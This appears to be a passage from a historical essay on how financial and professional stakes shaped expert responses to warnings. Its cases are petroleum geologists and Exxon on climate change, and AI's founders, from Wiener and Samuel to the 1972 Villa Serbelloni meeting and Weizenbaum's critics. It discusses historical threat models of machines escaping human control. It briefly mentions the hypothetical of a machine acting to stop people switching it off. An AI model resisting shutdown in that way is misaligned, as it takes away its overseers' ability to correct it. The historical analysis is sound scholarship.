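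The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) adopted its first well-known position in October 1999. Lee Gerhard, who co-chaired the study group behind it, describes the preparation with pride in AAPG's *Committee to Study Climate Fact Sheet*. The association held public panels in 1996 and 1998 with critics and supporters of the idea of human influence. The study group worked for a year and wrote a long report, which the Government Affairs Committee turned into a policy statement. Gerhard wrote that no other society had given the issue as much thought. The executive committee approved a statement describing projected warming as "well within documented natural variations" of the past, as quoted in the association's magazine, AAPG Explorer. The statement gave this as the scientific reason for opposing a carbon tax and any implementation of the Kyoto Protocol before the US Senate ratified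 it.

The conclusion does not follow, because natural changes in the past do not tell us what is causing the present one, and neither the past changes nor the present cause settles whether to tax carbon. A great deal of study went into the statement, but the association was asking climatologists to show that the warming would exceed anything in the geological record before it would count as a reason to act. Motivated reasoning tends to produce this kind of uneven standard of proof. But Gerhard also wrote that "Geologists own the study of past climates," and people who had spent their careers on that evidence could be expected to give it full weight.

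In 2004 several AAPG members proposed a pocket card that geologists could hand out to the public. It ended with the claim that all the principal causes of climate change are "beyond the control of human beings". Reviewers disagreed about the card. Early in 2006, while the card was still unpublished, AAPG gave its Journalism Award to the novelist Michael Crichton for *Jurassic Park* and *State of Fear*. In *State of Fear* Crichton treats global warming as a hoax, and environmentalists stage natural disasters to frighten the public about it. In May the executive committee voted to put the card before the members, who had until October to comment through the association's website.

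The award caused more trouble than the 1999 statement. Daniel Schrag, a geochemist who directed Harvard's environment centre, called it "a total embarrassment" that reflected "the politics of the oil industry", according to WellWiki's *American Association of Petroleum Geologists*. An oil industry magazine also criticised the choice. The association's executive director, Rick Fritz, replied in Oil & Gas Financial Journal's *AAPG responds to award criticism* that many members valued the novel for its questions about global warming science and "its relationship to emotion and money". He also said that there was not yet enough data to determine the human effect on the climate, and that AAPG had members on both sides.

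Grist quotes a newsletter in which AAPG's president, Lee Billingsley, reported that some members were threatening not to renew unless the association altered its position on climate change, and that others had already resigned. The executive committee renamed the prize the "Geosciences in the Media" award. In January 2007 Billingsley appointed a seven-member committee to write a new climate statement, and the association posted the draft online in May and received 93 responses. In AAPG's *EC Reviewing Climate Statement*, Billingsley wrote that some members believed human emissions have a very minor influence on climate, while others believed they caused a large percentage of the last century's warming. He said neither position "would best serve AAPG and its members", but did not say which he thought was true.

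The Government Affairs Committee and Billingsley then rewrote the draft, according to AAPG Explorer, and the executive committee approved it in July 2007. The final text is available on a sceptic's blog as *AAPG Position Statement On Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2009). The association said its members were "divided" on the degree of human influence. In 1999 it had claimed that projected warming fell well within natural variation, but it now claimed only that the warming "could fall" within it. It also dropped its opposition to Kyoto and called lower emissions a worthy goal, while noting the cost. An earlier proposal may have gone further. Daily Kos, a left-wing American blog, described a proposed AAPG statement that attributed twentieth-century warming to both human and natural factors. The approved version has no such sentence.

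The association also created a standing committee on climate change in 2007 and closed it a few years later. In a column on the AAPG website, the leadership listed the questions it had considered, among them "Will taking a stand help us find oil and gas?" and whether public involvement would create or save jobs in petroleum geology. It answered no to all of them. It also acknowledged that petroleum geologists had no particular expertise on the atmosphere, which is a good reason to leave the subject to others, although the association had spoken on it in 1999. The column is unusually frank in showing that the leadership chose silence for the industry's sake, without claiming that the warming is not real.

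Some of the association's leaders did not doubt the science. Around 2016 a past president, the treasurer and two colleagues wrote in AAPG Explorer's *Climate Change Discussions Should Evoke Policy Discussions Within AAPG* that carbon dioxide and methane from human activities had made "measurable contributions" to rising temperatures. All four had careers in oil and continued to look for it after accepting the warning. They wanted members to plan for carbon taxes and rising seas and to leave the atmospheric science to organisations that worked on it daily.

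In autumn 2019, at almost the same time as the survey by Myers and colleagues, AAPG polled its members about whether to issue another statement. AAPG Explorer's *AAPG Climate Change Poll Results* reports 3,226 replies, 1,152 of them with comments. The executive committee could identify 183 commenters who rejected human-caused climate change and 141 who accepted it. Acceptance was therefore 44% among the commenters it could classify, compared with 84% among academic economic geologists. Commenters on both sides believed that the science supported them.

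The 40-point difference suggests that the recent agreement among academics had not spread to the industry, and so that closeness to oil matters, but the two figures are hard to compare. People who comment on a poll are not typical of its respondents, and 63% of the respondents were aged 60 or over. *AAPG Climate Change Poll Results 2020* (AIPG Texas, 2020), which republished the results for the state's professional geologists, estimates that only about 9% of the members replied.

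The executive committee also consulted the association's Corporate Advisory Board to make sure that a new statement was in line with corporate members and sponsors. The text it approved in 2020, printed in AAPG Explorer, deals with energy demand, stewardship and carbon capture. It does not address the cause of recent warming, and it places climate science "outside the core competencies" of the association. In 2024, after an article by Gerhard had again offended some members, who again threatened to leave, the president wrote in AAPG Explorer (*AAPG's Position on Climate Change?*) that AAPG had no overall climate policy statement because it "could not possibly make everyone happy". She then reprinted much of the 2020 text as common ground.

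People with very similar jobs took opposite sides throughout this dispute, so working in oil did not determine an individual's opinion. It had a clearer effect on what they could say as a group. The association first disputed the warning, then reported that its members were divided, and later left the question out. It never accepted that people were the main cause of climate change.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

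Oil companies also employed scientists to study the climate. Exxon began serious work on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, and its researchers built climate models and published in scientific journals. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected every known forecast of global temperature that the company's scientists reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

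Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts by Exxon's scientists were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched both the forecasts of academic and government researchers and the warming that followed. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, while those the NASA climatologist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and they expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right.

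In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes compared the company's research papers and internal documents with the opinion pieces it paid newspapers to print. Around 80% of the papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the newspaper pieces did, and 81% expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it misled people, pointing out that its scientists published openly and accusing its critics of selecting documents. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and Mobil had placed many of the earlier newspaper pieces, so some of the contrast between the research and the public statements is between two different companies. But Exxon's own chief executive, Lee Raymond, also publicly questioned in 1997 whether the Earth was warming at all. The internal documents reached the public through journalists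 and archives, and an unflattering document is more likely to come to light than a dull one. However, the journal articles were always available, and their forecasts agree with the internal ones.

Exxon's scientists had as clear a stake as anyone, because an oil company paid them, but this did not visibly bias their forecasts. The type of work may have protected them, since a temperature forecast comes from equations that colleagues elsewhere can check, which leaves less room for a convenient interpretation than a general judgment about whether the danger is serious. This fits the contrast between sponsored drug trials and the reviews of passive smoking. The company also had a good reason to want accurate forecasts, since it was planning investments that would last for decades, but it had no such reason to be accurate in the newspaper space it bought. Few newspaper readers see journal articles,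 so the scientists could be candid in journals without much disturbing the company's public message.

Exxon's record therefore weakens the idea that a financial stake necessarily stops experts from understanding a danger. It doesn't show that experts who understand the danger will be heard, because Exxon decided what the public would read.

### What climate scientists stand to gain

In *State of Fear*, Crichton accused climate researchers of shading their findings to win government grants, and Fritz echoed the accusation when he mentioned money. It deserves an answer because climate scientists do have a stake of their own, as Revelle's requests for research money showed. A field that studies a worldwide danger can expect more support than one that studies a curiosity, and this incentive would make its warnings weaker evidence.

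The incentives are more complicated than the accusation implies. Governments pay for research on open questions, so a scientist who wants more grants for basic climate research has a reason to stress what is still unknown. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) did this in 2007, when it said its members were divided and asked federal agencies to expand research into the basic controls on climate. Academic earth science also depends on oil money. In a recent column, an AAPG president reminded university researchers that much of their field exists because of the generosity of people in the oil business. A geology professor who doesn't want to offend donors has a reason to say less about warming.

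Climate scientists have also faced attacks for their warnings. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported a discernible human influence on the climate. Cook recalls that this sentence "forever changed the life" of Ben Santer, the lead author responsible for it. Critics then accused Santer of tampering with the report.

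Scientists who exaggerate for money should produce forecasts that turn out too high. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues checked a number of earlier predictions in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) and concluded that climate scientists lean towards understatement. Sea level is one of their better examples. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been under 2. The IPCC's 2007 projections then left out a possible acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because researchers could not agree on how to calculate it.

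Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution to the values of science itself. Researchers prize restraint and scepticism, and they expect a dramatic claim to damage them more than a cautious one if it proves wrong. Critics who call them alarmists may make them more cautious. Fermi's caution about the chain reaction was an earlier example of the same habit. The fear of being wrong about a dramatic claim gives climate scientists an interest in not warning, which Crichton left out.

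Brysse and colleagues based their finding of understatement on selected cases, and other forecasts were too high. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the world has warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade. Hansen's 1988 forecasts were also too high, largely because he overestimated future greenhouse gas emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), the most systematic check for temperature, compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers adjusted for the difference between expected and actual emissions. There is little sign of a consistent error in either direction for temperature, but forecasts of ice loss and sea level rise have more often been too low.

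Exxon's forecasts are the best evidence against the accusation that grants bias climate scientists. In the experiment by Babcock and colleagues, students with opposite stakes read the same evidence and made very different guesses. Exxon's scientists and academic scientists also had opposite stakes, but both expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. They read each other's papers and sometimes worked together, so they could have shared a mistake, but temperature measurements have since ruled out a large one.

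## How computer makers and AI's founders answered warnings, 1956–1976

Temperature records eventually showed that Exxon's scientists had forecast warming well. The people who argued about thinking machines between 1956 and 1976 had no such record to appeal to, so a historian has to look at what they stood to lose, what they said, and whether their arguments hold up. Three disputes left enough evidence to do this. IBM and the mathematician Norbert Wiener disagreed about whether computers could escape human control. In 1972, ten men met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, then the usual British name for AI. In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a book attacking his colleagues.

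### IBM and the "quick moron"

In the 1950s, IBM had more to lose from fear of computers than any university laboratory. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). People in the offices and factories where these machines would go were reading alarming things about them. Ensmenger (2010), a historian of computing, quotes the question "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" from Collier's magazine and a prediction in Fortune that "office robots" would do away with the human element.

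IBM began trying to calm the public about computers in the early 1950s. Ensmenger counts the company's help with the 1957 film *Desk Set* as part of this effort. In the film, reference library staff at a television network fear that a computer will take their jobs, a fear the story treats as naive. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck describes how IBM's sales staff presented the computer as a "quick moron", a very fast machine with no ideas of its own.

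The trade newsletter The Four Hundred (2014) gives a more dramatic version, in which orders for IBM's 701 computer dried up because buyers feared for their jobs. IBM then announced that it would suspend AI research, and sent out its sales force with the line "computers can only do what we program them to do". The newsletter gives no sources, and its order of events is doubtful, since the 701 came out in the early 1950s, before AI had a name, and IBM still supported the field after the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. According to National Academies Press, the company welcomed John McCarthy to its laboratories after the meeting, and its researcher Nathaniel Rochester helped him develop the programming language LISP while visiting MIT in 1958 and 1959. The internal report that opposed broad support for AI dates from about 1960. National Academies Press doesn't explain the reasons for that opposition,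 so the link between nervous customers and the end of the research is plausible but unproven.

The sales campaign shows IBM's conflict of interest as a computer seller, which differed from that of an AI researcher. IBM reassured its customers that machines would never do what AI researchers hoped to make them do. If customers had taken the phrase "quick moron" literally, they would have concluded that Rochester was wasting the company's money. AI researchers at IBM therefore had reason to dislike both the warnings and the company's answer to them.

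The message accurately described the payroll and accounting programs that IBM's customers ran, and it was respectable opinion well into the 1960s. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program, and that a programmer must tell it "not merely what to do, but how", in minute detail. But an IBM engineer had already written a program that did not fit this description.

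### Wiener's argument

Wiener's main example in a December 1959 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science was Arthur Samuel's program, which played checkers (draughts) and got better with practice. The journal Science printed the lecture the following May. Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His reputation rested on automatic machinery, but he had no computers to sell and no AI laboratory to fund. Newspapers had been reporting his fears for years, and Hong lists a New York Times story from May 1959 headed "Mankind Warned of Machine Peril".

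In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He thought it dangerous to conclude from this, as people did, that a machine's makers would always control it and could change its course whenever they liked.

He began by explaining how the checkers program worked. A simple game-playing program gives points to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its earlier games and works out which point values would have best separated its wins from its losses. It then uses those values when it resumes play.

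Suppose the program counts a captured piece as 2 points and each available move as 1 point. A capture that leaves it with three fewer available moves scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the program chooses a non-capturing move that scores 0. After reviewing its old games, it raises the value of a piece to 4. The same capture now scores 4 − 3 = 1, and the program takes the piece. The programmer chose the features and wrote the rule for revising the points, but the program got the 4 by applying that rule to its games. To know in advance which move it would make, he would have had to do all its calculations himself.

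Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were clearly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He admitted that they were clumsy in the end game, because they judged positions by the same criteria throughout, and that chess programs played only at the level of a fair amateur.

Wiener also argued that speed mattered. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build, but that could happen long after the machine had finished its task, too late for their criticism to prevent anything. A driver whose senses react too slowly may hit the wall before he knows he should brake. So a working off switch isn't enough if the people in charge lack the information to know when to use it.

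Wiener also warned that a machine may pursue a purpose its users did not intend. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt from a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained to direct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since nobody could survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the game's scoring rules differ from the country's aims, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere once a machine is running, "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

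This is very close to the argument that Stuart Russell makes today about machines with fixed objectives. The main difference is that Wiener's machines do harm because people don't know in time that they should turn them off, while Russell's would act to prevent people from doing so. Wiener also worried about a conflict between intelligence and obedience, and compared capable machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have managed their Roman masters. But he offered this as an analogy and did not explain how a checkers program could come to manage people.

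At the end of the article, Wiener wrote that a researcher who believes his science serves human ends needs to keep re-examining that belief, but can only partly do so, because a science develops over a much longer time than one person's career. He thought even an honest scientist would find it hard to see where the work was going, and he did not accuse anyone of protecting their income.

### Samuel's refutation

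Samuel answered in Science in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

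The claim that nothing comes out of a computer that was not put in is true if "put in" means that the program and its data fully determine what the computer does. This holds for the checkers program too, since the figure of 4 in the example above follows strictly from the programmer's rule and the record of games. The claim is false if "put in" means that the programmer foresaw or intended what came out. Samuel was in a good position to know this, because he had reported in 1959 that his program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it, and he could not have put in a skill he didn't have.

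The comforting conclusion also requires that people can stop or correct whatever comes out, which does not follow from either reading. A machine with no will of its own, like the bottle factory, can do exactly what its program determines and still do it too fast for anyone to interfere, or carry out an instruction that its owner comes to regret.

Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he concedes in his remark about subsidiary intentions. A machine that derives intermediate goals from the goal its programmer gave it may derive some that the programmer never thought of and would have forbidden, which is how Wiener's war machine goes wrong. The choice between magic and mechanical man also leaves out Wiener's position, which required neither. Wiener claimed that literal obedience was dangerous, and a machine doesn't need free will to obey literally.

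Samuel was partly right. Machines had no wills, and Wiener had invited that reply by choosing fables, including one about a genie that has vowed to kill the man who frees it. That genie is malicious, but Wiener wanted to warn about a servant that obeys too exactly. Samuel was also right that responsibility belongs to the people who give the instructions. The danger was remote in 1960, because people could still have removed any computer from whatever it was running. Samuel's argument, however, was one of principle and did not depend on what computers were doing at the time.

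The two men's views were closer than their exchange suggests. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men*, Wiener said that there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand, but he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people who did not trouble to find out what machines can and cannot do. Samuel could have agreed with that. Their practical disagreement was about whether careless people could correct the bad results they got from their computers. Samuel thought they could, while Wiener thought they might not get the chance.

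### Was Samuel defending IBM?

Samuel's argument closely resembles his employer's sales message. Newspapers also connected the two, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 article headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". A reader who knew about the "quick moron" campaign could fairly have given the refutation less weight.

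Samuel (1962) went beyond the company line in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The company's sales department was telling customers that computers were morons, and calling AI a myth would have suited that message better. He also wrote that AI dealt with problems that ought "in all justice" to go to machines, although they now seemed to need human intelligence. He was defending his field as much as his employer, so he had to say both that the machines would become capable and that nobody should fear them.

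Samuel still held this view two decades later, when he had left IBM and was at Stanford. The mathematician P. R. Masani had asked him to comment on a 1952 paper in which Wiener was much calmer about automation than he later became. Samuel (1981) contrasted it with Wiener's later writing, which he said showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and judged that the later fears had proved largely unjustified. In one draft he added that Wiener's followers were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". He told Masani that disagreeing with Wiener so much had made it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

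If Samuel had only been protecting IBM's sales in 1960, he would probably have softened his position after leaving the company. He hardened it instead, which suggests that he believed what he wrote. But motivated reasoning also produces sincere beliefs, and his 1981 comments contain a possible sign of it. In 1952 Wiener had thought machines safe partly because they were far less complex than brains. Samuel noted that this gap had narrowed a great deal, "but the conclusion is still valid". He may just have been consistent, since his own reason, that machines have no will, had never depended on their complexity. In another of the drafts, though, he wrote that advances in computing since Wiener's death would have greatly increased Wiener's worries, which is an odd thing to say if he considered them refuted.

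### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Samuel denied the danger outright, but the AI researchers who met on Lake Como twelve years later did not. The meeting was Donald Michie's idea. He had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, become a geneticist, and then helped found Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence. Powell found that in April 1971 Michie was planning to discuss "some very startling social repercussions", including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's picture of their own intellect. He wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". The Rockefeller Foundation, which had also paid for the Dartmouth meeting, agreed to host it at its Villa Serbelloni for five days in June 1972.

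Michie prepared by gathering papers, mostly from people he knew. One was by I. J. Good, his friend from Bletchley, on machines more intelligent than people. Another was by Weizenbaum, who complained that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect everyone else. The most thoughtful was by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had previously worked with Michie at Edinburgh. Gregory, who did not attend, argued that the important questions were about responsibility and that nobody could settle them by adding up good and bad outcomes.

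The ten who attended included McCarthy, by then at Stanford, two researchers from Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, one from IBM and one from Mitsubishi. One of the Xerox researchers, Robert Taylor, had earlier run the Pentagon office that paid for most American AI research. The only participant from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". William Olson, the director of the villa, thought the group "badly needed" anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference, but the organisers listed her with the wives.

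The researcher Cordell Green wrote up the group's list of dangers, which was remarkably complete for men who supposedly had a stake in not seeing the dangers of their work. Machines might take over decisions and reduce people's freedom. People might lose control of systems too complex for them to understand. Automatic networks running cities might disregard human values. Dictators, whom the group called "political megalomaniacs", might use machine intelligence, and so might democratic majorities, through better techniques of "social detection, persuasion and coercion". Countries might enter into cut-throat competition.

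They also had some remedies. Green's notes suggest that governments might monitor access to large databases, and propose research on programs that could understand other programs. Later that year Michie recommended in print that computer programs be audited. But the group left open whether merging people with intelligent machines would be good or bad. Powell takes this, and their preference for technical remedies, as a sign of how much they valued unrestricted research.

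In the conclusion they all signed and sent to the Rockefeller Foundation, they called for no action. They acknowledged that "increasingly important social consequences" were following from computer science and automation, and added that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. "Any significant degree" is too vague to show when the wait would be over, which suggests that they delayed partly for convenience.

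### Whether 1972 was too early

McCarthy thought 1972 "too early to speculate" about the social effects of AI, Balfour was unsure that the time was right, and Olson reported similar doubts among the group. These doubts were partly justified. The Serbelloni group worked mostly on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules for a machine to manipulate. Powell points out that researchers later largely abandoned this approach in favour of neural networks, which learn from examples, and that several of the dangers on the list came about through methods the group never considered. Detailed safeguards for the programs of 1972 would probably have been useless for the systems that later caused those dangers.

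But several of the dangers did not depend on machines as intelligent as people. A government could already keep track of its citizens with an ordinary database, and programs that nobody fully understood already existed. It made no sense to wait for machine intelligence before dealing with these dangers. The group could also have taken useful steps that were not technical, such as inviting the political scientists that Olson missed or agreeing to meet again.

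McCarthy also applied an uneven standard of proof. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, which Powell quotes, he predicted that AI would help people understand much better what different policies would lead to. That was speculation too, and AI had achieved little by 1972 to support it. If it was too early to guess at the harm machines would do, it was also too early to count on them to solve the problem. His optimism may have been sincere, since he would hardly have kept working on AI for sixteen years without it.

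Michie had reason to believe that many of his colleagues took the danger seriously, because he had given the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. The later poll of sixty-seven computer scientists used the same questions. AI Impacts finds it unclear who ran this poll, but Powell, working from the archives, treats it as Michie's. About half of those who answered the question about a machine takeover called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

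Some people who thought the question silly may have left it blank, so the true share who were worried could be smaller. Respondents could also be both worried and hopeful. Most expected that reaching the goals of machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. Almost none expected human-level machines within twenty years, and many expected them in fifty years or more.

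Those dates make postponement easier to understand. Someone who saw a substantial risk fifty years away could reasonably leave it to others for a while if the necessary precautions would take much less than fifty years. The conclusion from Villa Serbelloni does not estimate how long they would take. Michie published the results in Nature, so it is hard to argue from this episode that the field was hiding its fears.

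### Lighthill and Michie's money

Michie's funding was in danger while he was arranging the meeting. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who held Newton's old chair at Cambridge, to review the country's AI research. Lighthill concluded that the field had delivered much less than it promised. He wanted money to move away from "building robots" and towards industrial and biomedical uses, and he particularly criticized the kind of work Michie did. The council published the report in 1973, but Lighthill submitted it in 1972, and Michie knew roughly what to expect. In February he wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it".

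Powell shows that the plan for the meeting changed over the same months. At first Michie proposed to discuss only dangers. By the time the group met, its terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad, and Green's notes give the benefits about as much space as the risks. The benefits in the notes include better computer aids for artists and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to scientific understanding. The title had also dropped the word "responsibility", and the meeting was now about "social implications". Powell thinks the threat to Michie's funding and a wider shortage of government money for basic research in both countries may help explain the change.

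Lighthill's complaint, however, was that AI did not work, while a warning that intelligent machines might take over the world assumes that it will work extremely well. So it isn't obvious that Michie would have protected his grant by playing down the danger. Talk of takeover might have made him look ridiculous to a reviewer who thought his robots could barely cope with simple tasks, or it might have made his research sound important. A long list of industrial benefits was a safer reply to Lighthill, which fits the change that Powell found. Michie's funding trouble therefore does more to explain why the group added the benefits than why it did nothing about the dangers.

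Lighthill's review also did not threaten most of the people who signed, because only Michie and Peter Landin, of Queen Mary College in London, were AI researchers at British institutions. The others worked in the United States or Japan, apart from Balfour, a banker.

Michie's behaviour afterwards is also evidence against a simple link between money and silence. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study by the same group, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it among the others. He tried to bring them together again on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time because he lacked money and participants. He also planned to invite a historian from Oxford and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and before 1984 he proposed that Edinburgh should teach it to undergraduates.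 Over these years he came to write about it mainly to Balfour, the only participant from outside the field.

The conflict-of-interest explanation predicts that people with more to lose will be more dismissive of warnings. Michie had the most to lose in 1972, since he was under direct attack, yet he was the most persistent in raising the subject. McCarthy, who faced no review like Lighthill's, wanted to wait. Two men are a small sample, and Michie was a lifelong socialist who had long believed that scientists answer to society, so his politics may have outweighed his interests.

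### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Weizenbaum's complaint differed from Wiener's. He had become famous for ELIZA, a program of the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to talk about automated therapy. Both disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people were coming to treat judgement as calculation, and that we ought not to give computers some tasks, such as those of a judge or a therapist, even if they could do them. He accused his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of never asking what their work did to humanity.

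Parts of this had been circulating for years. Hong quotes a 1963 article in Science in which the psychologist Ulric Neisser warned that the shallow motives of computer intelligence would matter a great deal if people used it for "social decisions". Gregory had discussed the prospect of a machine judge in the paper that Michie took to Villa Serbelloni. Powell notes that the Serbelloni group and Weizenbaum were both concerned about programs nobody understood, unexpected side effects, and what computers would do to people's image of themselves.

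They disagreed about what should follow. Weizenbaum thought that some research was wrong and that researchers should decline to do it. He criticised the Pentagon's work on speech recognition, for example, because he saw little use for it outside military command and monitoring conversations. According to National Academies Press, the Pentagon had committed $3 million a year for five years to that programme, and the money went to some of the country's leading AI groups.

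Michie reviewed Weizenbaum's book unfavourably. He wrote that a committed scientist who believes, as he did, that reason, knowledge and technology are "on balance, forces for good" would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". This objects to Weizenbaum's tone and states Michie's own faith, but it doesn't address whether a computer should be a judge. Someone could believe that technology is good on balance and still agree with Weizenbaum about judges. Michie clearly accepted that machine intelligence had dangers, since he had spent four years trying to get people to discuss them. He seems to have objected to an attack on science in general, and perhaps to the claim, untrue in his case, that he and his friends had never thought about the subject.

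McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book*, objected partly to Weizenbaum's manner and politics. McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent, attributed some of its objections to the politics of the New Left, and feared that such vague and vehement moralising would encourage authoritarians to decide which research scientists could do. These points don't answer Weizenbaum's arguments, although the last is a fair worry about his remedy, since somebody would have to decide which research counts as "obscene", his word for the research people should refuse to do.

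McCarthy also answered some of Weizenbaum's arguments. Weizenbaum implied that computers could not reason usefully about human affairs but did not name a task they would never be able to do, and McCarthy was right that this made the claim untestable. McCarthy agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do. The hard cases were tasks that are fine for a person but supposedly wrong for a machine, such as psychiatric interviews. He compared Weizenbaum's unease about these to the old religious objections to dissecting the human body, which people eventually dropped while still respecting the dead.

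The comparison is clever, but it misses part of Weizenbaum's point. If a machine passed exactly the same sentences as a good human judge, and the value of judging lay entirely in the sentences, nothing would be lost and McCarthy would be right. Weizenbaum would say that a defendant is also owed a decision by someone who can understand what the punishment means and who has to answer for it. The two men disagreed about whether judgement is valuable only for its results, and no fact about computers could settle that. McCarthy assumed, or came close to assuming, that results are all that matter, so he treated the moral objection as if it were really a technical doubt. Weizenbaum made this mistake easy by mixing the moral claim with predictions that machines would fail.

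The field does not appear to have silenced Weizenbaum. The newsletter of the American computing society's AI group printed McCarthy's review with contributions from Benjamin Kuipers and Weizenbaum, who kept his chair at MIT. The historian Zachary Loeb, whom Powell cites, describes Weizenbaum as "lonely" within his research community. That is a real hardship even for a tenured professor, and a younger researcher who shared his opinions might have noticed it.

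### How far Powell's explanation goes

IBM, which sold computers, issued the flattest denials of danger in these two decades. Grant-funded researchers mostly conceded that there were dangers but put off doing anything about them, and they rejected Weizenbaum's demand that they stop some of their work. Powell argues that the postponement was self-interested. She calls it "disingenuous" to claim that 1972 was "too early", and attributes the claim to both threats to funding and the researchers' own political hopes for the technology.

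Powell has the best published evidence on the episode, and she corrects an older picture of Weizenbaum as a lone heretic among people who never considered the matter. But "disingenuous" implies that the researchers did not believe what they said, and her evidence on McCarthy suggests that he did. He wanted to wait because he was convinced that AI would help solve the problems it created, which is convenient for an AI researcher to believe but not insincere. Powell also takes the phrase "too early to speculate" second-hand, from Margaret Boden's 2016 book on AI. Boden says on the same page that McCarthy refused to go to Villa Serbelloni, but Powell shows that he went.

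She establishes that Michie was under funding pressure when his plans changed. She doesn't produce a letter connecting the two, or any sign that the American participants feared for their money. She says further research will have to establish how the two motives worked in each person. The records of the Pentagon agency that paid for McCarthy's laboratory and had employed Taylor would be a good place to look. If its officials were uneasy about talk of danger, the American signatories had a reason unrelated to Lighthill to keep their conclusion bland.

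## How the warning passed to philosophers and transhumanists, 1980–2016

While Michie was failing to bring his group together on Spetsai, AI researchers were giving up the forecasts that had made the subject seem urgent. Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and traced old predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. He collected only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. He knew of no survey between Michie's poll and 2005 that asked experts when they expected such machines.

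Embarrassment was part of the reason. In 1970 Life magazine had quoted Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, and one with "incalculable" powers some months later. Minsky denied having said it, but other founders had made confident predictions in print that proved wrong. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he opened a panel where senior researchers urged their colleagues not to overclaim again, and the phrase "AI winter" comes from that discussion.

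A researcher with these memories had a professional reason to avoid the warning. It assumed that machines would become extremely capable, and such claims had already damaged the field's credibility. Unlike a tobacco company's reason for denying harm, the fear of looking foolish discouraged hopeful predictions as much as frightening ones.

### Good's last invention

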